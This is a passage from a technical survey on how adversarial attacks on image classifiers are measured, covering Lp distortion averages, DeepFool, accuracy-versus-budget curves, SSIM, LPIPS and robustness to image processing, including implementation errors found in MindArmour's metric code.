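In MindArmour, part of Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore, the function for average distance does divide by the norm of the original image. *Source code for mindarmour.evaluations.attack_evaluation* shows that it does this for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms of each successful perturbation, then averages the results. The function's documentation calls the output just an average distance and doesn't mention the division. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, MindArmour's L2 figure would be roughly a thirtieth of an undivided one, so a reader who knew only the metric's name could think the two figures came from different attacks, one thirty times subtler than the other.

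Two details of the code can also make the results misleading. If the attack never succeeds, the function returns −1 for all three norms. According to its documentation, lower distances are better for the attacker, so a script that sorts attacks by this number would rank one that always failed first. The code also adds 10⁻¹⁴ to the image's norm to avoid dividing by zero. For an all-black image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 would get a ratio of 10¹⁴, and that one image would dominate the average.

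### Fixed-budget attacks mostly return the budget

If an attack changes every value by ε, the L2 ratio is ε divided by the image's root-mean-square brightness. This is because the perturbation's norm is ε times the square root of the number of values, the image's norm is its root-mean-square brightness times the same square root, and the square roots cancel. For ε = 8/255, or 0.031, and a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, the ratio is 6.3%. The ratio doesn't depend on the classifier, which affects the average only by determining which images count as successes.

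Guo and colleagues' results show this. They attacked five versions of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, one undefended and four trained with different defences. The first column of figures below gives each network's accuracy under PGD with an L-infinity limit, and the other columns give ALDp values in per cent.

| Network | Accuracy under L-infinity PGD | FGSM | L1 PGD | L2 PGD | L-infinity PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
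| Undefended | 0.0% | 6.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| PAT | 35.1% | 6.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| TRADES | 36.7% | 6.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| ALP | 39.8% | 6.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| AWP | 55.5% | 6.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 6.0 |

The networks range from defenceless to fairly robust, but the values in the FGSM column barely differ between them, and those in the L1 and L2 columns don't differ at all. These values reflect the attacker's settings and the brightness of the test images.

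*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) gives the usual reference budgets for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. At those budgets, the L2 norm is about 1.74 for FGSM perturbations and 0.5 for L2 PGD perturbations, a ratio of 3.5. The table's figures of 6.5 and 1.9 have a similar ratio, 3.4, so they are consistent with p = 2 and the standard budgets.

Only the L-infinity PGD column shows a visible difference between the undefended network and the others. PGD takes many steps, and if the gradient changes sign between them, some values finish inside the limit instead of at its edge. This probably happened more often with the undefended network. The increase from 5.4 to 6.1 therefore reflects the path of the search, not a 13% gain in robustness. Accuracy under the same attack rose much more, from 0% to between 35% and 40%.

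### Are L-infinity attacks the hardest to see?

On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues report higher ALDp for L-infinity attacks than for L1 and L2 attacks, although they conclude that L-infinity attacks are less perceptible and give lower ALDp as one reason. For the undefended network, ALDp is 0.7 for L1 PGD, 1.9 for L2 and 5.4 for L-infinity, and the order is the same for all four defended networks. L1 attacks are also the least visible on CIFAR-10, and L-infinity attacks the most visible, by the study's two other measures of visibility, one of which is structural similarity.

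The ImageNet results only slightly support the conclusion. L-infinity PGD had a lower ALDp than L2 PGD only on the undefended ResNet-50, at 7.5 against 8.8. On the four defended networks, its ALDp ranged from 9.0 to 10.2, while that of L2 PGD was still 8.8. L1 PGD had the lowest ALDp on every network, with a value of 2.0 on the undefended ResNet-50.

These results do not justify the opposite conclusion either. On CIFAR-10, the L1 attack made smaller changes but was also much less effective. The undefended network kept 51.5% accuracy under it, compared with 0.9% under L2 PGD. Raising the L1 budget until the attack worked as well would also raise its ALDp. The undefended ImageNet network is a better comparison, because all three attacks cut its accuracy to 0.0% and L1 PGD did so with about a quarter of the distortion. Even there, the L-infinity attack may have had far more budget than it needed.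 Half the budget might have cut accuracy to 0.0% as well, with about half the ALDp.

The choice of p also favours some attacks over others. An L-infinity attack limits only the largest change to any pixel value, so it spreads its change over the whole image and produces a perturbation with a large L2 norm. To compare attacks built for different norms, a tester would have to find the smallest perturbation each one needs to reach the same success rate, then measure them all with a single norm. A minimum-distance attack finds the smallest perturbation directly.

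### Distance to the class boundary

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined a robustness score for classifiers that has the same form as ALDp with p = 2. For each test image, they divide the L2 norm of the perturbation that DeepFool finds by the L2 norm of the image, then average these ratios over the test set. Here, a higher value is meant to indicate a more robust classifier, because DeepFool's distance depends on where the class boundary is.

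DeepFool starts from a case where the distance to the decision boundary can be calculated exactly. Suppose a two-class classifier computes a score f(x) = w · x + b, where w is a list of weights, and picks a class by the score's sign. The boundary is flat, and the distance from x to it is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. With a score of 0.25 and weights of norm 5, the distance is 0.05. For a neural network, DeepFool uses the gradient in place of w and recalculates it after each step.

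With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other class's boundary and moves the image toward the nearest, which may not be the boundary of the class with the second-highest logit. For example, if a class's logit is 2 below the predicted class's and the gap closes at a rate of 10 per unit of distance, its boundary is 0.2 away. A class whose logit is 3 below has a closer boundary, only 0.1 away, if its gap closes at a rate of 30. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. They lengthened the final perturbation by 2% to make sure it crossed the boundary.

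The distance found by DeepFool, or any other attack, is an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary. A weaker search finds a point across the boundary that is farther away, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

The table compares Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' L2 scores for four networks when they used DeepFool and when they used FGSM.

| Network | Dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | FGSM ÷ DeepFool |
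|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 |

A weak attack can also produce the wrong ranking of classifiers. GoogLeNet tolerates about a third more distortion than CaffeNet when measured with FGSM, but CaffeNet tolerates about 40% more than GoogLeNet when measured with DeepFool, whose figures are much closer to the true minimum.

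FGSM's crude single step explains only part of the gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran FGSM with the same ε on every image, the smallest that fooled the classifier on 90% of images, so most images received more change than they needed. FGSM also spreads its changes in a way that suits L-infinity better than L2. In L-infinity, its scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were only about two to three times DeepFool's.

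The choice of attack also affected their test of a defence. They trained Network in Network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness after each extra pass through the data. FGSM overestimated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass, which DeepFool detected. In a separate experiment, training the same network on DeepFool's own examples raised its DeepFool score by about 40%. This result is harder to interpret because DeepFool supplied both the training examples and the measurement, so some of the gain could be resistance to DeepFool in particular.

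Software can also make an attack weaker than it should be. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, found programming errors in five places, and showed that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. Many implementations return the last adversarial example they find, even when an earlier one had a smaller perturbation. AttackBench keeps the one with the smallest perturbation. A published distance should therefore come with the names of the attack and the software, and the software version.

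### Medians and accuracy-versus-budget curves

Using the median instead of the average is a simple way to fix some of these problems. If failures count as infinitely distant, the median is the perturbation budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. In the invented case above, the weak attack succeeds on only 20% of images, so its median is infinite and it no longer looks subtle. Extremely large distances also don't skew the median. But the median is only one point in the distribution, and two attacks with the same median can differ greatly on the hardest images.

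An accuracy-versus-budget curve keeps the rest of the information. For each budget ε, it shows the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, which is the share whose distance is greater than ε. Suppose a minimum-distance attack on ten images finds L2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4. The zero belongs to an image that the classifier mislabelled without any attack.

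| Budget ε | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 90% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

The curve starts at clean accuracy and falls to zero if the attack works on every image. The area under it equals the average distance over all ten images, here 0.87. If the tester stops at a maximum budget, an image still classified correctly at that point counts in the area as if its distance were that budget, whereas ALDp would leave it out.

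A fixed-budget attack can also produce such a curve, but it takes more computation. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest ε at which each attack worked, as described in the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. For FGSM, they first tried a series of values and then narrowed the interval by repeated halving. The first stage is probably useful because FGSM can succeed at one ε and fail at a larger one, so halving alone could miss the smallest ε that works. When the attacker had full access to the network, they ran an iterative relative of FGSM for 20 steps at every ε they tried.

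They also plotted accuracy against the number of steps the attack could take. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, they plotted results at 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps. If accuracy is still falling at the last point, the attack needed more steps, and the classifier's true accuracy under attack is lower than the plot shows.

Curves help when comparing attacks as well as classifiers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, found that comparisons between attacks gave conflicting results under different settings, and proposed comparing them over a whole range. Cinà and colleagues score an attack by the area under its curve. They combine all the attacks in their benchmark into a reference attack, which takes the smallest distance that any of them found for each image, and use its curve as the best available estimate of the true one. The optimality score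 is:

(clean accuracy × ε₀ − the attack's area) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − the reference area)

Here ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. If the ten distances above came from the reference attack, ε₀ would be 2.4 and the product would be 2.16. An attack with an area of 1.20 would score (2.16 − 1.20) / (2.16 − 0.87), or 0.74. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best known distance on every image, though smaller perturbations may still exist.

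### Current practice

Guidelines have recommended reporting full curves of accuracy against perturbation budget for years, but RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard, still ranks classifiers at a single budget for each norm. It runs AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and reports the accuracy that remains. These accuracies are easy to compare and avoid the problems of averaging distortion over successful attacks, but the ranking applies only to the chosen budget.

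Scionis and colleagues tested how much this matters with 20 defended CIFAR-10 models and 10 defended ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. When they varied the budget, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under L2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two under L-infinity. They saw only one pair of L-infinity curves cross beyond the reference budget, so most of the L-infinity reordering presumably happens at smaller budgets. Some reordering there is unavoidable, because at a budget of zero the ranking depends only on clean accuracy.

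To draw the curves, the researchers combine several minimum-distance attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image. A tester can choose 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The researchers selected the combinations using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on all 13 models in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity.

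The comparison slightly favours the new method. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Wherever the true curve flattens as it falls, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker. The reference distances also came from the same pool of attacks as the combinations. The margins are small, with AutoAttack scoring between 93.7% and 99.99% on the 13 models and the largest combination scoring between 98.3% and 99.95%.

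Scionis and colleagues also propose a ranking of classifiers that doesn't depend on a chosen budget. They imagine an ideal classifier that does as well on each image as the best real model in the pool, and divide the area under each model's curve by the area under the ideal one's. Every real curve has reached zero by the time the ideal one does, and the divisor is the same for all models. The ranking therefore matches one by average distance, with distances not divided by image norms and mislabelled images counted as zero.

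This is a better average than ALDp for judging a classifier, because it leaves no image out and uses a strong attack. But a few very resistant images can still raise it. If the largest of the ten distances above were 4.4 instead of 2.4, the average would rise from 0.87 to 1.07, even though accuracy would be the same at every budget below 2.4.

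## Structural similarity and other measures of visible change

Faint speckle is easy to see on a plain sky but may be invisible in grass, although its Lp norm is the same in both places. Structural similarity (SSIM) and several later measures are designed to account for such differences. Researchers report them alongside Lp distances as evidence that people would not notice a perturbation, but most of these measures cannot show that.

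### Brightness, contrast and structure

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM to predict how people rate damaged pictures. It compares matching patches x and y of two images in three ways:

- Luminance: l = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1), where μ is a patch's average brightness.
- Contrast: c = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2), where σ is the standard deviation of its brightness.
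- Structure: s = (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3), where σxy is the covariance, which is positive if the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places.

The luminance term equals 1 only when the patches have the same average, and the contrast term only when they have the same standard deviation. Apart from its constant, the structure term is the ordinary correlation between the patches. Raising a patch's brightness by 10% gives a luminance term of about 2.2/2.21, or 0.995, whether the patch is dark or bright. This roughly fits Weber's law, which holds that people notice relative rather than absolute changes in brightness.

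Wang and colleagues multiply the three terms and set C3 to half of C2. The top of the contrast term is then 2(σxσy + C3), which cancels the bottom of the structure term and leaves:

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)] × [(2σxy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)]

The structural similarity index compares two images within an 11-by-11-pixel window with Gaussian weights, moving the window one pixel at a time and averaging the results. Identical images score 1, and the score can fall below 0 if one image reverses the other's pattern. The window covers about a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, so each local comparison takes in a much larger share of the image than it would in a large photograph.

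Average structural similarity (ASS) is the mean SSIM between successful adversarial examples and their originals:

ASS = (1/n) · Σ SSIM(x_adv, x)

A higher value is better for the attacker. Like average Lp distortion, ASS leaves out failed attacks and can therefore flatter a weak one.

Wang and colleagues altered one photograph in five ways, all with the same mean squared error and so the same L2 distance, and found that the SSIM differed. Shifting the brightness gave an SSIM of 0.990 and stretching the contrast gave 0.917. Scattered black and white pixels gave 0.775, blur 0.705 and JPEG compression 0.695.

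Wang and colleagues also collected viewers' ratings of 344 pictures compressed with JPEG or JPEG 2000, and SSIM predicted the ratings better than the other measures they tried. The ratings ran from "bad" to "excellent", so they mostly concern damage that people could see. A picture can also keep its quality after a visible change. Wang and colleagues remark that the contrast-stretched picture has very high quality, although anyone can easily tell it from the original. A high ASS is therefore weaker evidence that a change is invisible than it seems.

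### The same noise on smooth and textured patches

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues' settings give C1 = 0.01² = 0.0001 and C2 = 0.03² = 0.0009. Suppose an attacker adds noise that is independent of the picture and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale). The noise has a variance of 0.0004 and, because its mean is zero, leaves the luminance term at 1.

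On a perfectly flat patch, σx² and σxy are 0 and σy² is 0.0004. The score is 0.0009 / 0.0013, or about 0.69.

On a textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.2, σx² and σxy are both 0.04, and σy² is 0.0404. The score is (0.08 + 0.0009) / (0.0804 + 0.0009), or about 0.995.

The large difference has some basis in human vision, because busy texture hides small changes, an effect called contrast masking. It also makes ASS depend heavily on the images used. The same attack at the same strength will usually produce a lower ASS on images with plain backgrounds.

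### Constants on the wrong scale

The constants C1 and C2 keep the formula stable when a patch is almost black or almost flat. Without them, the flat patch would score 0 no matter how faint the noise was. An earlier index by Wang and Bovik lacked them, and Wang and colleagues attribute its poor predictions mainly to flat regions.

Constants that are too large cause the opposite problem, because they outweigh the variances that SSIM is meant to compare. Two published versions can have this problem. Guo and colleagues give the constants as 0.01 and 0.03, without squaring them. MindSpore's MindArmour code sets them to (0.01 × 255)² and (0.03 × 255)², or about 6.5 and 58.5, which are correct only for brightness from 0 to 255. The table applies each version to 0-to-1 data with the noise from the example.

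| C2 | Flat patch | Patch with σ = 0.05 | Patch with σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.926 | 0.995 |
| 0.0009 (Wang and colleagues) | 0.692 | 0.937 | 0.995 |
| 0.03 (Guo and colleagues, as printed) | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| 58.5 (MindArmour) | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |

With MindArmour's constants, even an all-black image and an all-white one score 0.87 on 0-to-1 data. The correct constants give 0.0001.

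These scores follow from the published formula and code, but don't establish which constants produced any particular published result. Guo and colleagues' reported scores suggest that they did not use the printed constants on 0-to-1 data. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, a C2 of 0.03 would give even a flat patch a score of about 0.97, but their ASS for FGSM was between 0.930 and 0.955. They may have squared the constants in the code and left the squares out of the paper.

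MindArmour's code also scores each colour channel separately and always divides the total by 3, so two identical grey images stored with a single channel score 0.33 instead of 1. It treats the last dimension of the array as the channels. If CIFAR-10 images are stored with their three channels first, the code counts the 32 columns as channels, and identical images score about 10.7.

A smaller error affects images on the correct scale too. Wang and colleagues rescale the window's weights to add up to 1, but MindArmour does not, and its weights add up to about 0.9996. The code therefore computes a nonzero variance for a flat patch. In the first example, this raises the score on mid-grey from 0.69 to about 0.73.

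### ASS and perturbation sensitivity distance in published tests

In their DEEPSEC experiments on CIFAR-10, Ling, Ji and colleagues measured the average structural similarity (ASS) between original and attacked images. It was 0.710 for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at ε = 0.1, 0.940 for the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps, and 0.998 to 1.000 for the L2 attacks. They judged ASS the least sensitive of their measures of visibility and unsuitable for comparing attacks.

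Their objection is fair for the L2 attacks, whose scores differ by at most 0.002. But a measure of visibility should give nearly equal scores to changes that nobody can see, so scores close to 1 are not in themselves a fault. ASS clearly separated FGSM from BIM. All of these figures depend on DEEPSEC's attack code, and Carlini argues that incorrect implementations in that code made the attacks seem much less effective than they are.

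Perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) builds in contrast masking directly. It divides the change at each pixel by the standard deviation of the original image in a small square around that pixel, then adds up the results:

PSD = (1/n) · Σ over images · Σ over pixels · |change at the pixel| / (standard deviation around it)

A lower value should mean a less visible perturbation. A change of 0.02 contributes 0.1 where the local standard deviation is 0.2, and 1 where the standard deviation is 0.02. In a perfectly flat area the standard deviation is zero, so any working program needs to set a minimum to avoid dividing by zero. The choice of minimum can dominate the result for images with plain backgrounds. Guo and colleagues print the formula without absolute-value bars around the change, which, taken literally, would let increases and decreases cancel.

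The table gives their results for undefended networks, with both measures in per cent.

| Attack | ASS, CIFAR-10 | PSD, CIFAR-10 | ASS, ImageNet | PSD, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 PGD | 99.9 | 2.9 | 97.3 | 17.0 |
| L2 PGD | 99.1 | 22.7 | 77.9 | 90.0 |
| L-infinity PGD | 95.2 | 59.1 | 77.5 | 69.4 |
| FGSM | 93.0 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 127.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the attacks in the same order. On ImageNet, L1 PGD was the least visible attack by both measures, but the order of the other three differed. Of those three, FGSM was the least visible by ASS and the most visible by PSD.

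The PSD figures also don't quite fit the formula, which sums over pixels. ImageNet images have about fifty times as many pixels at the usual 224-pixel size, so the sum should be far larger, but FGSM's PSD is less than twice as large on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues probably averaged over pixels instead.

A second oddity, harder to explain, is that FGSM's average Lp distortion on CIFAR-10 barely differs between the five networks, while its PSD ranges from 70.9 for the undefended network to 201.4 for one of the defended ones. Each average covers only the successful examples, so the images differ between networks, and a few very smooth ones could account for part of the gap. Cancelling signs, or a local standard deviation taken from the altered image, could also produce it. The gap is therefore not good evidence that attacks on the defended network are almost three times as visible.

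### Why a small Lp distance does not settle the matter

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

Two images can look alike without being a small pixel distance apart, because a slight rotation or shift hardly changes how a picture looks but changes almost every pixel value. In two CIFAR-10 examples from earlier work, such a change altered at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values. The L2 distance was at least 15.8, more than thirty times the usual limit of 0.5.

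To show that a small distance isn't sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people in total. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, and another saw adversarial examples that the researchers had tried to keep similar to the originals. A third group saw pictures altered by about as much in the same norm, but in a way meant to mislead people as well as the network.

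| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Meant to look similar | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% correct | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited each picture by hand until the network mislabelled it, trying to change as few pixels as possible. Changing about 35 of the 784 pixels made people choose the wrong digit almost every time, and they were confident in their answers.

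The digit result is convincing. The results for photographs are less relevant to current practice, because an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 limit and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual limit. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to mislead people at smaller distances. They also measured whether people could still name the object, which is a much easier test for an attacker to pass than whether people notice the change.

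Their results with photographs offer some support for SSIM as a measure of visible change. At the same L2 distance, viewers' accuracy was 89% when the attack started from images with high SSIM and 57% when it started from images with low SSIM. In the L-infinity study, they pushed SSIM up or down after every step, with a similar effect.

SSIM has the same two faults as Lp distance, though. It can give a low score to two pictures of the same thing, as when a rotated picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against its original. It can also give a high score to pictures of different things. Pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 that one of them scored against a noisy copy of itself. Swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig left an SSIM of 0.95.

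### The point at which people notice

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used Lp norms in attacks, half of them because other papers had done so. They then measured visibility more directly by asking people to increase a perturbation with the arrow keys and stop as soon as the picture looked different from the original. Each participant did this for three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) and ten perturbation patterns, including those produced by FGSM and PGD. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

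If an Lp norm matched human vision, people would stop at about the same norm for every pattern in a given photograph. They did not:

- In L1, the typical stopping point on the panda was 1,068,581 for the FGSM pattern and 8,928 for 96 scattered pixels.
- In L2, the typical stopping point on the macaw was about 1,049 for the PGD pattern and 4,402 when every value moved by the same amount.
- In L-infinity, people noticed a change of 12 brightness steps in a large square on the cat, but needed 35 in a small rectangle.

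Sen and colleagues changed the red value of 288 pixels in a picture of a cat, either scattered at random or grouped around its eyes. People typically noticed the change at 37 steps when the pixels were around the eyes and at 62 when they were scattered. For any p, the two patterns have the same Lp norm at the same step, so no Lp norm can explain the difference. The norms don't take account of what the pixels show, such as the eyes that people look at.

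SSIM failed the same kind of test, as did the distance between the Inception v3 network's last-layer features. On the macaw, those features had typically moved by 13.6 when people noticed the PGD pattern, but only 1.8 when they noticed the scattered red pixels. The larger shift under PGD is to be expected, since the attack moves the network's features as far as it can for a given change in the picture.

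Sen and colleagues report that the L3 norm came closest to human judgement, but that ranking is less secure than their main result. To put the measures on a common scale, they divided each one by its value between the original photograph and a black image, then compared the spread of the stopping points. This method gives a small spread to any measure that is tiny for all slight changes, even if it varies greatly in relative terms. For example, stopping points of 0.01 and 0.03 would rank above 0.50 and 0.55, although the first pair differs by a factor of three and the second by a tenth.

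The experiment also made detection easier than it often is in practice, because participants could look back at the original at any time. Someone checking uploaded photographs usually has no original to compare them with.

### LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), from 2018, compares what a neural network computes from two images. A program runs both through a network already trained to recognise objects and takes the features, which are lists of numbers describing each position in the image, from several layers. As *GreedyPixel* (2025) writes it:

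LPIPS(x, y) = Σ over layers l · [1 / (HₗWₗ)] · Σ over positions · wₗ · ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(y)‖²

Here φₗ(x) is the list of features at one position in layer l, scaled to length 1, and Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width. The weights wₗ are learned from human judgements. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.98, their squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.98, or 0.04. The formula then weights this distance and averages it with those at the other positions. Identical images score 0, and a lower score means greater similarity. Versions exist for several networks, including AlexNet and VGG, and their scores are not interchangeable.

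The human judgements come from the BAPPS dataset. Viewers saw a reference picture and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, report how well several measures agree with those choices over 36,344 comparisons. Guessing would score 50%, and no measure could reach 100% because viewers often disagreed. LPIPS scored 69.8% with AlexNet, SSIM 63.1% and L2 distance 63.2%.

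SSIM did no better than L2 here, unlike in Wang and colleagues' results. BAPPS covers many kinds of distortion, including the output of programs that sharpen or colour pictures, while Wang and colleagues' ratings covered only two kinds of compression. On the 12,227 comparisons where all viewers agreed, the scores rose to 92.4% for LPIPS, 80.8% for SSIM and 79.7% for L2. LPIPS is clearly the best of the three, at least for differences that people can see.

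### Attacks on the measures themselves

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker can fool it much as they would a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu took comparisons in which viewers unanimously agreed which of two copies was closer to a reference image. They slightly altered the copy that a measure had ranked closer, and counted the attack as successful if the measure then ranked the other copy closer. They limited PGD to changes of about 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale and FGSM to about 6, and checked by eye that the changes were hard to see. A third attack altered a single pixel.

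The table gives the share of judgements that each attack reversed, counting only judgements on which the measure agreed with people before the attack. DISTS is another measure built on network features, designed to tolerate small differences in texture.

| Measure | Agreement with people, all comparisons | FGSM | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
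| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 69.8% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 68.1% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 68.9% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched human judgements most often but was among the easiest metrics to fool. DISTS matched them almost as often and resisted FGSM and PGD better than L2 did, so a metric that matches human judgements well doesn't have to be easy to fool. PGD reversed more than half of SSIM's judgements, even though SSIM uses no network.

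An attacker can sometimes fool a measure without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu combined slight warping with PGD to make pictures that fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then tried the same pictures on other measures. In the strongest test, the pictures reversed 43% of the correct judgements made by the VGG version of LPIPS, 26% of SSIM's and 12% of L2's.

These attacks gave a picture a lower similarity score than its appearance warranted. Someone publishing a new attack on a classifier has more reason to look for the opposite, a visible change that gets a good score. Ghildyal and Liu's results don't directly show how easy that is, but Sharif and colleagues' face swap shows that SSIM can be high despite an obvious change. The risk is greatest when the attack itself optimises the measure. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes attacks that search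 for the smallest change according to a perceptual measure. A good score on that measure is then partly a result of the search, so an independent check needs a different measure or human viewers.

Researchers have tried to make the measures harder to fool. E-LPIPS averages LPIPS over many random transformations of the images, but Ghildyal and Liu's transferred images still reversed 33% of its correct judgements. R-LPIPS uses adversarial training, in which the measure learns from attacked images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) instead builds its measure on an adversarially trained CLIP network.

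### What recent evaluations report

Recent papers usually give an Lp limit along with SSIM, LPIPS and often the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For 8-bit images, PSNR in decibels is 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error), so a higher value means a smaller change. For images of a given size, PSNR adds no information to L2 distance. An attack that changes every value by 8 steps has a PSNR of about 30 decibels on any picture, and Wang and colleagues' five altered photographs each have a PSNR of about 25 decibels.

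*Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) adds CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look. This is useful because many SSIM programs use only the brightness channel. Wang and colleagues also used only that channel in their tests, and warned that it might not be enough for colour images in general.

*RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, shows how SSIM and LPIPS change with the L-infinity limit.

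| Limit | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

*RAID* does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible, even at 8/255, because a low distance does not by itself show that people can't see the change. Its SSIM of 0.85 at that limit is well below the 0.95 to 0.96 that Guo and colleagues found for L-infinity PGD on CIFAR-10, apparently at the same limit. The two studies used different images and attacks, and possibly different SSIM settings, so a threshold such as "SSIM above 0.9" can't carry over from one study to another.

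LPIPS and SSIM scores for a perturbation are easier to interpret alongside scores for a familiar change. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 and an average SSIM of 0.892 for an attack limited to 8/255. Saving the same pictures as nearly lossless JPEG files gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and trimming two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. Measured by LPIPS, the attack changed the pictures about as much as the tiny crop did. The perturbation was still visible on close inspection in a minority of pictures.

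A perturbation with the same LPIPS as the two-pixel crop could be easier to see than the crop. Measures that compare images position by position tend to penalise small shifts heavily, as the rotated horse's SSIM of 0.36 shows, but a person would rarely notice a two-pixel crop.

Different measures can also rank the same methods differently. *Anti-I2V* (2026) presents a method that perturbs personal photographs to protect them from programs that turn them into videos. The method ranked last of six by SSIM, at 0.80, and fifth by PSNR, but third by LPIPS. It works in a colour space designed to match human vision, and *Anti-I2V* argues that SSIM and PSNR penalise colour changes that people hardly notice. This is plausible, but it would have to be tested with human viewers.

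Researchers conduct studies with viewers only "sometimes", according to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks. One of the larger studies is in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced an attack that warps a picture instead of changing its colours. In 2,740 trials, 93 people saw an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the warped version 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. People given more than two seconds might do better.

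## Whether adversarial examples survive blur and compression

Many systems process images before classifying them, so researchers measure how often adversarial examples still fool the classifier after this processing. They report either the share that still work or the share that no longer do.

### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate in 2016. Let c(x) be 1 if the classifier labels image x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let T stand for the processing. The destruction rate is:

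d = Σ c(x) · [1 − c(x_adv)] · c(T(x_adv)) / Σ c(x) · [1 − c(x_adv)]

The denominator is the number of images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The numerator is the number of those images that get the right label again after processing. If an attack fools the classifier on 600 images that it had labelled correctly, and blur restores the right label on 150 of them, d is 25%.

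Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, the share of adversarial examples that stop fooling the classifier after processing, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Each attack could change any pixel value by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of the examples made by FGSM and by BIM, its repeated version, and under 20% of those made by the least-likely-class attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression did more damage, with destruction rates of up to 80–90% for BIM and the least-likely-class attack, which both take many steps. No type of processing destroyed every example. FGSM's examples were the most robust, followed by BIM's and then the least-likely-class attack's.

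The attacks ranked in the same order when Kurakin and colleagues printed the pictures and photographed the printouts. The table gives destruction rates for randomly chosen pictures.

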